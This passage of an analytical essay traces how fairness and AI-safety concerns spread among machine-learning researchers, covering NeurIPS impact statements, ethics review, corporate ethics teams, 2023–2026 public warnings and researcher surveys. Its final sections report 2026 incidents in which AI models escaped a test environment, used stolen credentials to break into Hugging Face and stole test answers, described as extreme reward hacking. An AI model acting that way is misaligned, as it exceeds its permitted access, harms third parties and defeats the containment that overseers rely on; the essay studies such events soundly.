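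The prominent researchers may still have mattered. Without Dwork's earlier theory, far fewer people might have been ready to respond in 2016, and Kleinberg's involvement may have brought in theorists who ignored the news coverage. Tracing the researchers who first wrote about fairness in 2017 and 2018 to their supervisors and coauthors would show how much of the growth came through the early theorists.

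## Conference rules and company teams as channels of spread

Conferences and companies can also spread a concern by making it part of researchers' jobs, even if the researchers aren't persuaded that it matters. In 2020, NeurIPS required every author to write about the social consequences of their work. Large technology companies had also hired teams to study fairness and safety, though they later closed some of these teams.

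### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

In 2018, Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that researchers discuss the harms of their work as well as its benefits, according to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022). In 2020, NeurIPS general chair Hugo Larochelle and program chairs Hsuan-Tien Lin, Maria-Florina Balcan, Raia Hadsell and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato made this a rule. The conference's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a broader-impact statement on the "ethical aspects and future societal consequences" of the work, both positive and negative. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit.

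According to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), the organisers reasoned that machine learning now affected society so much that researchers had to think about misuse and failure as well as useful products. Researchers whose papers were very theoretical could write that the question did not apply to them.

The conference also tried a separate ethics review. Ordinary reviewers could flag a paper, and if its technical reviews were strong, it went to a group of ethics advisers. Of more than 9,400 submissions, 13 reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. The 2020 call explicitly allowed the conference to reject a paper on ethical grounds alone, although Liu and colleagues write that it could not do so until 2021.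 The organisers had ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of a weak statement.

In under four months, five senior researchers used their official positions to change what thousands of authors had to do, without needing to convince any of them. The rule also brought fairness and safety researchers together. Barocas and Raji from the fairness side and Stuart Russell from the safety side helped to organise a workshop on it, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020). Jan Leike, who had led the work on simulated worlds for testing accidents, co-wrote a guide for authors.

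### What the authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. About 90% of the papers made some attempt at one. The average statement was 169 words long and the median was 138, or about one paragraph. Effort depended heavily on the paper's subject.

| Subject area | Opted out | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 words |
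| Optimization | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 words |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included a statement, although the organisers had let theorists opt out. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had the longest statement of any paper, at 4,337 words. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis.

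The words "fairness", "bias" and "biases" appeared 884 times in the statements, "privacy" 403 times and "safety" 202 times. Word counts are a rough guide, but a team led by Priyanka Nanayakkara read 300 of the statements and, according to Ashurst and colleagues, found a similar ranking: bias in 24%, robustness or reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, interpretability in 10% and effects on labour in 6%. Catastrophic risk is not among the common topics in either study. By 2020, then, a machine-learning researcher with no special interest in social questions who was asked for a possible harm was much more likely to think of unfair treatment than of losing control of an advanced system.

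Authors also tended to emphasize positive effects over negative ones. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 synonyms of "negative" per statement. This measure is crude because an author may mention a medical use as a benefit without calling it one.

The main source for opinions of the exercise is *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020), an online survey of 50 people, about three-quarters of whom had submitted a paper that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and more than 75% believed that reviewers had ignored it. Among all respondents, 56% said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% said it was. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another valued the rule because it "forces researchers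 to reflect on the impact of their research". A survey of 50 volunteers can show the range of opinion in a field of this size, but not how common each view was.

### Compliance without conviction

When the NeurIPS organisers announced the rule, Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher in Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020). Prunkl and colleagues also warned that researchers might see ethics as a formality at the end of a project, and that a reassuring paragraph might give readers a false sense of security.

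The following year provided a rough test, because the new program chairs dropped the compulsory section. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explain in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors had asked for more guidance and flexibility. The chairs replaced the section with a list of questions about limitations, code, data and research ethics, including whether authors had discussed any potential negative impacts on society. "No" was an acceptable answer. Any discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

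Liu and colleagues searched the accepted papers and found that 768 of them (32.9%) discussed social impact. About 90% had attempted to do so the year before.

Part of that fall probably has other causes. A paragraph on harm now took space from the results, the question covered only negative effects, and the search relied on phrases such as "societal impact", though Liu and colleagues read a dozen of the papers the search had not flagged and found no missed statements. But a drop from nine papers in ten to one in three is hard to explain unless many authors had written their statements only because they had to.

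The discussions that remained were often thin. In a random sample of 231, only 11% proposed a way to reduce the harm they described, and five papers (about 2%) had implemented one. Some authors attributed the danger to malicious users and others to whoever might feed the system biased data, treating both as largely unrelated to the method itself.

Defenders of the rule had its longer-term effects in mind. Raji told VentureBeat that her own education had given her little vocabulary for these questions, and that having to spend time on them would make researchers more reflective. She called the idea that only ethics specialists should judge a system "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Joe Redmon, who helped create YOLO, a widely used program for recognising objects in video, said he had given up computer-vision research because of its possible uses. His case shows that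 reflection can change what someone works on, though he had stopped before the rule existed.

The complaint fits the first two years better than the defence does, but we can't learn much from those years about students who have answered the question every year since their first paper. Jessica Hullman, who had worked with Nanayakkara on the statements, thought that authors had little reason to be frank and little training for the task. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she proposed that they cite existing critical research on their topic instead of improvising.

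A commenter replied that authors would copy the same few references from paper to paper, inflating those references' citation counts. The commenter suggested instead testing whether statements do any good by excusing a random half of NeurIPS papers from writing one and comparing the two halves a year later.

### How ethics review worked at full scale

In 2021, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them flagged papers whether or not the papers were likely to be accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the process as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The conference conditionally accepted eight papers, all of which met the ethical conditions, and rejected one.

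Chance played a large part in which papers reviewers flagged. In an experiment, two separate committees judged the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but still rarely. The specialists also disagreed. When two of them reviewed the same paper, they split over whether it raised any ethical issue in about a quarter of cases, and both found none in about 35%.

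Guidance to reviewers may also affect how often they refer papers for ethics review. NAACL, a leading language-processing conference, reports that its reviewers sent 8% of main-track papers to the ethics committee the same year, compared with 3% at NeurIPS.

Papers flagged for ethical concerns at NeurIPS had an acceptance rate of 16%, compared with 25.6% for all submissions. This is weak evidence that the concerns led to rejections, because some reviewers flagged papers they merely disliked. The process worked better when there was a clear fact to check. Late in the review period, the chairs searched the submissions for datasets that had been withdrawn by their creators, and found papers still using them.

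### Later rules, and what subject labels do to counts

The rules then spread from one conference to another. Bengio and colleagues list ICLR and three other conferences that had introduced ethical expectations by 2021. NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* acknowledges that language-processing researchers took much of their checklist from the NeurIPS one. In April 2023, after several years of drafting, NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, 2023, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*).

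ICML went back to a compulsory statement for its 2024 conference, but let authors paste in a sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". An author can therefore comply without thinking about the question, although the organisers warned that a pasted sentence would be conspicuous if someone later flagged the paper. NeurIPS kept its checklist and began rejecting papers that left it out. ICLR has been less strict, requiring authors to follow a code of ethics, but its ethics statement was still optional for the 2026 conference.

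Conferences also set the list of subjects that authors choose from when they submit papers. In 2020, NeurIPS offered "Social Aspects of ML", which covered AI safety, fairness and accountability, and privacy. ICLR later used a similar area called "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". Doctoral students can see from such a heading that the subject belongs at the conference, and organisers can use it to find suitable reviewers. These headings cause three problems for anyone counting papers.

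A combined label can hide changes in the topics it covers. Suppose it covers 50 papers about privacy, 40 about fairness and 10 about safety. If the counts in a later year are 20, 20 and 60, the number of safety papers has grown sixfold while the total is still 100.

A new area name can also bring in work that used to be submitted elsewhere. Once "alignment" is in the title, someone who used to submit papers on RLHF under reinforcement learning may choose the new area. Authors also choose only one primary area, so some relevant papers end up in other areas. The 2020 call listed fairness under both applications and social aspects. The 77 accepted papers in the social area, 4% of the total, therefore can't be taken as a count of either fairness or safety papers.

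The impact statements distort keyword counts in another way. Because of the rule, hundreds of 2020 papers about other subjects included words such as "fairness" and "privacy", and a year later many of these statements were gone. A full-text search would suggest that interest in these subjects jumped and then collapsed, although the research hardly changed. Searching only titles and abstracts avoids the problem.

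### Companies as publishers and users

Companies could spread a concern through machine learning because so many researchers in the field work for them or with them. In 2020, 39% of NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. By then several large companies had research groups on fairness. Google's Ethical AI team was among the best known, and Gebru, the coauthor of Gender Shades, co-led it with Margaret Mitchell.

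Companies also released free software that let engineers apply the new definitions with a few lines of code. IBM released AI Fairness 360 and Google released its What-If Tool in 2018, and Microsoft's Fairlearn followed. An engineer could use such software to check a lending model for equality of opportunity without reading the paper that defined it. These tools came out after the COMPAS dispute and the first FAccT, so they may have helped fairness research spread but cannot have started it.

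It is harder to find out whether anyone uses the research. In *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024) searched American patents and public code repositories for references to 1,747 responsible AI papers published from 2015 to 2022.

| Topic | Papers | Cited in a patent | Linked to a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 557 | 4.8% | 47.4% |
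| Privacy | 538 | 7.4% | 52.6% |
| Accountability | 318 | 2.8% | 41.5% |
| Explainability | 219 | 5.5% | 55.3% |
| Sustainability | 115 | 7.8% | 52.2% |

The code figures are probably too high, because Septiandri and colleagues built their collection partly by adding papers that already had public code. The median paper with code was linked to a single repository, which may be just the authors' own release. A repository shows that others could use a method, but it doesn't show that a company put the method into a product.

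By contrast, the 4.8% figure for patents is likely to rise. Septiandri and colleagues estimate that a paper takes more than eight years on average to reach a patent, but their sample covers only eight years, and most of its fairness papers come towards the end. Even then, a patent may cite a paper only in passing, and a company can change a product without patenting anything, as the companies named in Gender Shades did.

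Only 27 fairness papers were cited in patents, but they had received a quarter of all academic citations to the fairness papers in the sample. Inventors may look for the best work or just the best-known work, and this comparison can't distinguish between the two.

Universities generally contributed more of the research that reached patents or code, but some companies contributed nearly as much. Carnegie Mellon, the most productive institution, had 32 responsible-AI papers in the sample, and Google had 31.

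### Who pays for the criticism

Some researchers see this closeness to industry as a danger to the field. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of AI ethics with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. It reports that NeurIPS's top sponsors had included at least two large technology companies every year since 2015, and that all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent tie to such a company.

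The second finding is less worrying than it sounds. If 30% of suitable organisers have such ties, a workshop with six organisers will include at least one of them 88% of the time, even if no company tries to influence the workshop.

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) describes a subtler form of dependence at FAccT, in which researchers need the companies' failures to write about and the companies gain legitimacy by taking part in the discussion. Young, Katell and Krafft made a related argument in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (2022). They drew on medicine and public health, where people have long recognised a conflict of interest when a company pays for the evaluation of its own products.

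People who attended the conference had similar worries. One participant in *Four Years of FAccT* said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". Others hoped that industry could still contribute, because it employed many good researchers. Counting papers cannot settle whether companies discourage some questions, since the count leaves out the questions that nobody felt free to ask. The clearest evidence comes from open conflicts between a company and its staff.

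### When companies close the channel

In 2020, Gebru and several coauthors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper on the dangers of very large language models, such as their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from the internet. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the names of its employees. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and set conditions for staying. She wrote that if Google did not meet them, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December she learned that she no longer worked there, and she has said that Google fired her.

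Google said that Gebru had resigned and that it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, although the company needed two weeks for the review. He also said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Both sides agree that Gebru set conditions and that Google refused them. They disagree on whether that amounts to resigning, and on whether the objections to the paper were scientific or commercial.

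NeurIPS opened within a week. On the Monday, its organisers gave one of three Best Paper awards to the GPT-3 paper, which had a very long impact statement. According to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020), some researchers were by then refusing to review Google's papers, and Google employees were calling the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". The company fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files out of its systems. Samy Bengio, who had managed both women and chaired the NeurIPS ethics review that year, resigned in April.

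Other companies later cut similar teams. Twitter laid off most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, during the mass layoffs after Elon Musk's takeover. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate office for responsible AI. Meta broke up its responsible-AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI work.

Safety teams were no more secure. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to new products. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more closely with the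 rest of its research. Sutskever's prominence as a founder of the company and one of the most cited researchers in the field did not protect the team.

Research continued elsewhere after these closures. The AI Index's yearly count of fairness papers more than doubled between 2020 and 2023, a period that included the conflict at Google and the first round of cuts. Gebru founded an independent institute, and Leike went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of work. But people outside a company usually can't examine its unreleased models or delay a launch, and those who left had been in a position to try.

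## Public warnings by well-known researchers, and what surveys of the field show

Since 2023, several well-known researchers have left their companies so that they could speak more freely, and have warned that AI could kill everyone. Others have signed letters giving the same warning while keeping their jobs. If concerns spread from prominent people to the rest of the field, ordinary researchers' opinions should have shifted after these warnings. We can check whether they shifted because Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and several colleagues asked machine-learning authors nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

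### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Thousands of researchers signed it, including Stuart Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company to sign.

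In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could talk about the risks of AI. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. As Lichtenberg recalls in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner.

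At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a Californian nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the pause letter, which had asked for a specific policy, the Statement asked for no restrictions. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton, and Time called it their "most unified statement yet" about existential risk.

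David Krueger, the professor who had worked on alignment before it was popular, started the Statement. In testimony to Canadian members of parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he said that for most of his career human extinction had been "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. This sounds like Granovetter's crowd, in that a privately worried researcher who won't speak until others do needs to see a list of respected names. If that is how the Statement worked, it changed what people would say in public but may not have changed what they believed. Anonymous surveys can help separate the two because respondents don't risk their careers by answering.

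A signature is also weaker evidence of belief than it looks. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the Statement and within two days wrote that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements". In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) still considered catastrophic risk from AI and robotics worth worrying about.

Politicians reacted to the Statement faster than researchers could. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reports that Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, shared it and said his government was looking at it very carefully. Only a few months earlier, the White House press secretary had laughed at a question about extinction. This supports part of Shah's reasoning, that governments listen to prestigious experts.

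### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. Religious leaders and politicians also signed, so the total does not measure opinion among researchers.

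The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" is more informative because its signatories worked at the leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI development, in case that became necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, names Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. She also quotes Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, as saying they did not want a pause.

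According to the copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026), 1,134 people had signed by the end of the first day, 267 of them anonymously. Nearly a quarter withheld their names even though some of the most senior people in the industry had given theirs, which suggests that some of the old fear remained.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many of them toned this down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger as personally putting the risk at more than 10% within the next decade,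 and as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. According to Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), Paul Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". In October Yoshua Bengio published the essay "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

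Coxon was much less prominent than the people who had given similar warnings before him, yet his announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's criticism of OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma, who resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team seven months before Coxon. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. By September 2026 a majority of Americans already opposed new data centers. Once a post has spread widely, people may also take its claim more seriously because they keep seeing it. The speaker's standing seems to have mattered less than the audience's mood, though Coxon's account might have faded sooner if senior colleagues had not confirmed it.

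Hinton changed his mind, but most of the others did not, or not recently. As with RLHF, many of them held the view before they became prominent.

### The prominent people who disagree

LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at zero. He argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that language models don't understand the world or plan well enough to take over. He thinks more capable systems will need new designs, and he expects engineers to build limits into them and correct faults as they go, as they did with jet engines.

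The usual reply is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system could seek power because it is useful for reaching other goals, even if the system has no desire for power itself. LeCun can answer that this matters only if engineers give a very capable system a badly wrong goal and fail to notice in time. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will be able to learn from small failures before they face a large one. Researchers can reasonably differ on that, and past experience with aircraft or software doesn't obviously settle it.

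Researchers in AI ethics complained that the 2023 letters neglected the harm AI was already doing. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that virtually all critics of the letters shared this view. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the Statement "openly regulatory interference", because the companies that signed it had an interest in which rules governments wrote.

Two of the three people who shared the Turing Award warned of extinction and the third dismissed it, so it is hard to say what following prominent researchers would mean. In a cascade, these opposite choices would cancel out. Even a researcher who wanted to defer to Hinton would have to choose between different estimates. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his estimate as about 50%, while Lichtenberg gives it as 10% to 20%. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but added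 that nobody knows how to estimate it, as IBTimes Australia reports in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

### Three surveys of machine-learning authors

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports Grace's first survey, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) covers the next two. In all three, researchers were asked to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". They also said how much society should prioritise AI safety research, compared with how much it does now.

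| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When in the year | Mid-year | 12 June to 3 August | 5 to 24 October |
| Whose authors | NeurIPS, ICML | NeurIPS, ICML | Those two and four other venues |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | not given | 48% | 38% |
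| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. A different team surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports their median probability of an extremely bad outcome as 2%, from 524 respondents. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that the 2019 team reworded many questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. The apparent fall from 5% to 2% and rise back to 5% could easily come from the wording.

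### Opinion moved before the warnings

Support for more safety research rose by 19 points between 2016 and 2022. The samples for this question were small, at 167 and 263 people, so the true rise was probably between 10 and 28 points. Support rose by another two points from 2022 to 2023, with a likely range from a fall of four points to a rise of eight. Most of the measured change came before all the famous warnings, since the 2022 survey closed almost four months before ChatGPT came out and more than seven months before the pause letter.

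The surveys show no sign that researchers thought extinction more likely after the warnings. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell, as did the share who put it at 10% or more. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents directly how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The mean answer was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, with a median of 5% in both years, according to the 2024 preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues. A version of the question about people losing control of AI had a median answer of 10% in both years. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so the surveys could have missed a change of three or four points in the mean, but not a large one.

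Between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the date at which researchers expected machines to outperform people came forward by 13 years, after moving by one year in the previous six. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors are the obvious cause. Hinton and the typical surveyed author both shortened their forecasts in response to this progress, but Hinton also became more worried, while the typical author's 5% estimate stayed the same.

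It is hard to argue that ChatGPT worried both prominent researchers and everyone else, because the surveys show hardly any increase in worry among everyone else. ChatGPT may have reassured some people by being polite and useful while the warnings alarmed others, so that the two effects offset each other. The surveys can't rule this out, because ChatGPT's release and the warnings both fell between the same two waves.

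The question about priority asks whether society should give safety research more priority than it currently does. By October 2023 governments and companies were paying safety research much more attention than in the summer of 2022, so someone who wanted more in both years probably wanted a higher level the second time. Concern could therefore have grown somewhat even if the share of respondents who wanted more priority stayed the same.

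Shah's account fits the earlier rise better. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in the year of the first survey, and a rise of 19 points over the next six years is roughly what we would expect if concern spread slowly from a prominent paper. But GPT-3 also appeared in those years, and fairness became a mainstream subject. The survey's definition of safety research included work on understanding models and on policy, so a researcher could ask for more of it without thinking about extinction. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias, but it made no difference to their answers.

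Krueger's recollections fit the timing. He remembers professors coming to him with serious fears about extinction from 2021, and more often in 2022, before he started the Statement. Turnover is another possible explanation, since the field grew so much that many of the 2022 respondents can't have been publishing in 2016. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the probability people gave in 2023 for an extremely bad outcome. If newcomers were no more worried than senior researchers, their arrival would not have raised the average, at least on that question.

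### How much the survey numbers mean

Because 85% of the invited authors did not answer the 2023 survey, worried people could have been overrepresented. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the results. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only 10.3% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among people who had thought little or very little about the subject, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 5%, the same as for the whole sample.

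That last result supports the sample but raises doubt about the answers. If people who barely remember thinking about a question give the same number as everyone else, the number may be a polite guess rather than a belief. Someone who considers extinction very unlikely might well write 5% just to fill in the box. The preprint cites another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The AI authors had more relevant knowledge, but their 5% is still not a measurement of the risk.

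Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam who took the survey and regretted it, objected that it invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint and Grace's reply that it is important to know what most researchers think. Both have a point, because answers to a vague question can show that confident dismissal of the risk is not the normal view in the field, but not that researchers have examined the argument and accepted it.

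In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, down from 59% in 2022. Many of those respondents must also have put the chance of human extinction at a few percent.

These faults matter less for measuring changes over time, provided they stayed roughly constant. The surveys are therefore better evidence that concern rose before 2022 and then levelled off than of how worried researchers were in any one year.

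### Why researchers disagree

Other surveys suggest that the answer depends heavily on who is asked. In 2020, Perez found hardly any sympathy for safety concerns among leading language researchers. In a survey two years later, 36% of 327 language researchers said it was plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some had presumably changed their minds, but the survey was also anonymous, whereas Perez could count only people who had made their views known. The survey reached only about 5% of its target population. In 2023, a survey of 216 computer science professors found 72% optimistic about the eventual outcome of AI and 17% pessimistic, though a person can be optimistic overall and still give disaster a 10% chance.

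Field looked for the reasons behind the disagreement. The respondents fell into two loose groups. One saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and expected to be able to switch off a misbehaving system. The other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation. The first group knew less about safety research, and Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts would be a good first step.

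That may be right, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about instrumental convergence, and about 9% of the sample were professional safety researchers, who know the terms from their work. Field also randomly assigned participants one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after reading it. This is a much better test of whether explanation persuades people than the correlation is, though it only tests a brief explanation.

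In the same survey, 77% of respondents said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% said those risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently hold both views, but agreeing that researchers should be concerned is a much weaker position than wanting to hold back a technology.

Even specialists who take the risks seriously disagree about what should be done. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. All took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, but some thought campaigning for a pause had been a mistake.

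Researchers' views also vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because systems that design their successors might improve faster than people could follow. Academics were more sceptical than people at the leading companies that progress would become explosive. The interviewers chose whom to approach, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the field. Still, fame alone does not easily explain the gap between companies and universities. Company researchers see the newest systems first, and their employers tell investors to expect enormous progress.

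### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment. The models found an unknown software flaw that let them onto the open internet, then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Anthropic later disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests, and it describes these cases in "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (2026). State legislators who sponsored AI safety laws called such behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

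These incidents fit Shah's idea of a warning shot better than any earlier ones. They were visible, seriously weakened the claim that laboratories could contain their models, and were extreme cases of the reward hacking that the 2016 paper had described. A sceptic could still call them security failures, because the models were taking hacking tests and cheated to get a better score, not to gain power for its own sake.

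"Pacing the Frontier" appeared soon after the Hugging Face disclosure and is the closest thing to a visible response by researchers. Nolan writes that the break-in appears to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. But the signatories wrote mainly about AI systems that design their successors, a risk that Anthropic had publicised in June. Krueger told Nolan that many of them probably signed out of a general unease with several causes. The statement shows only that a particular group of employees agreed with a modest request, and nobody had asked the same people for their views in the spring.

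The only survey of researchers since the incidents is small. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to work on AI. According to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), apparently describing the same survey in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, says that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. About 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible.

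In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% preferred slower progress over the next five years and 38% preferred faster. A rise from 35% to more than half would be large, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it, even with 103 respondents. But the 2023 question was about AI progress in general and didn't offer stopping as an option, and the Cybernews survey may have attracted people with strong opinions. If the rise is real, three years of rapid progress could explain it without the break-ins. Most of the Cybernews respondents saw the main dangers in how people would use AI, so they may want to slow down for reasons other than fear of losing control.

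Public opinion is better documented. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in the week after Coxon's resignation, in which 48% supported a pause and 31% opposed one. Researchers might have shifted in the same direction, but they know more and have more to lose from a pause, so the public's answers are a poor substitute for theirs.

Shah expected a majority 1 to 10 years after the first warning shot. If that warning shot came in July 2026, the second step has barely begun, so the lack of a measured effect so far doesn't count against the forecast.

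### How close is Shah's majority?

No one has surveyed a group resembling Shah's 2,000 people on his three questions. The first question, whether someone's work relates to AGI, probably excludes few of them now. Shah said in the Ought thread that he interpreted it broadly, and work on language models would count.

The second test, understanding the main concerns, looks like the harder obstacle for ordinary researchers. In Field's survey, 67% claimed at least a little knowledge of the alignment problem, but only 37% claimed the same of instrumental convergence. If no more than 37% pass the second test, fewer than half can pass all three, whatever they think about superintelligence. The true figure is probably higher, though, because Shah would have looked in conversation for the idea rather than the term. People will also have learned a good deal since the survey, if only from the news.

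A 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues gives a partial answer on the third test. It summarised Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI system gives "exactly what you ask for, not what you want", and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But they did not generally think that working on it was more valuable than working on other problems, and only 35% wanted AI progress to slow down. Apparently only a minority agreed that development should wait for a solution, which is what Shah asked about.

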